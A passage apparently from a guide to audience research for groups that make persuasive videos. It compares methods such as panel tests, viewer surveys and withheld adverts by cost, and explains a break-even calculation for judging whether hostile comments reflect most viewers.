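| What objections or mistakes did we miss? | Read a random selection of comments | A few hours |
| Could most viewers be hostile? | Find the break-even ratio and judge whether it is plausible | Nothing |
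| Which of 50 rough drafts should we drop? | Simulated respondents, then people | Very low for the first step |
| Does this script change opinions? | Random assignment in a panel, 1,500 people in each of two groups | About $7,500 |
| What share of viewers is hostile? | Survey a random sample of viewers, with payments and reminders | Payments, plus help from the platform |
| Did the advert make people act? | Withhold it from a random group | The advert budget, plus a way to match actions to people |

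A group with $7,500 and an expensive video to make should usually spend the money on a panel test of the script, because it can still rewrite the script afterwards. A survey of viewers comes too late for that, though it can improve the next video. A group that already spends heavily on adverts should routinely withhold them from some people. It would only have to keep extra records and forgo whatever those people would have done after seeing the advert.

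A group with no research budget can still do the break-even calculation before it responds to a wave of hostile comments. If 95% of the comments are hostile, most viewers are hostile unless hostile viewers are at least 19 times as likely to comment as other viewers, so the group should probably take the reaction seriously. If 60% are hostile, hostile viewers are in the minority as long as they are more than 1.5 times as likely to comment.
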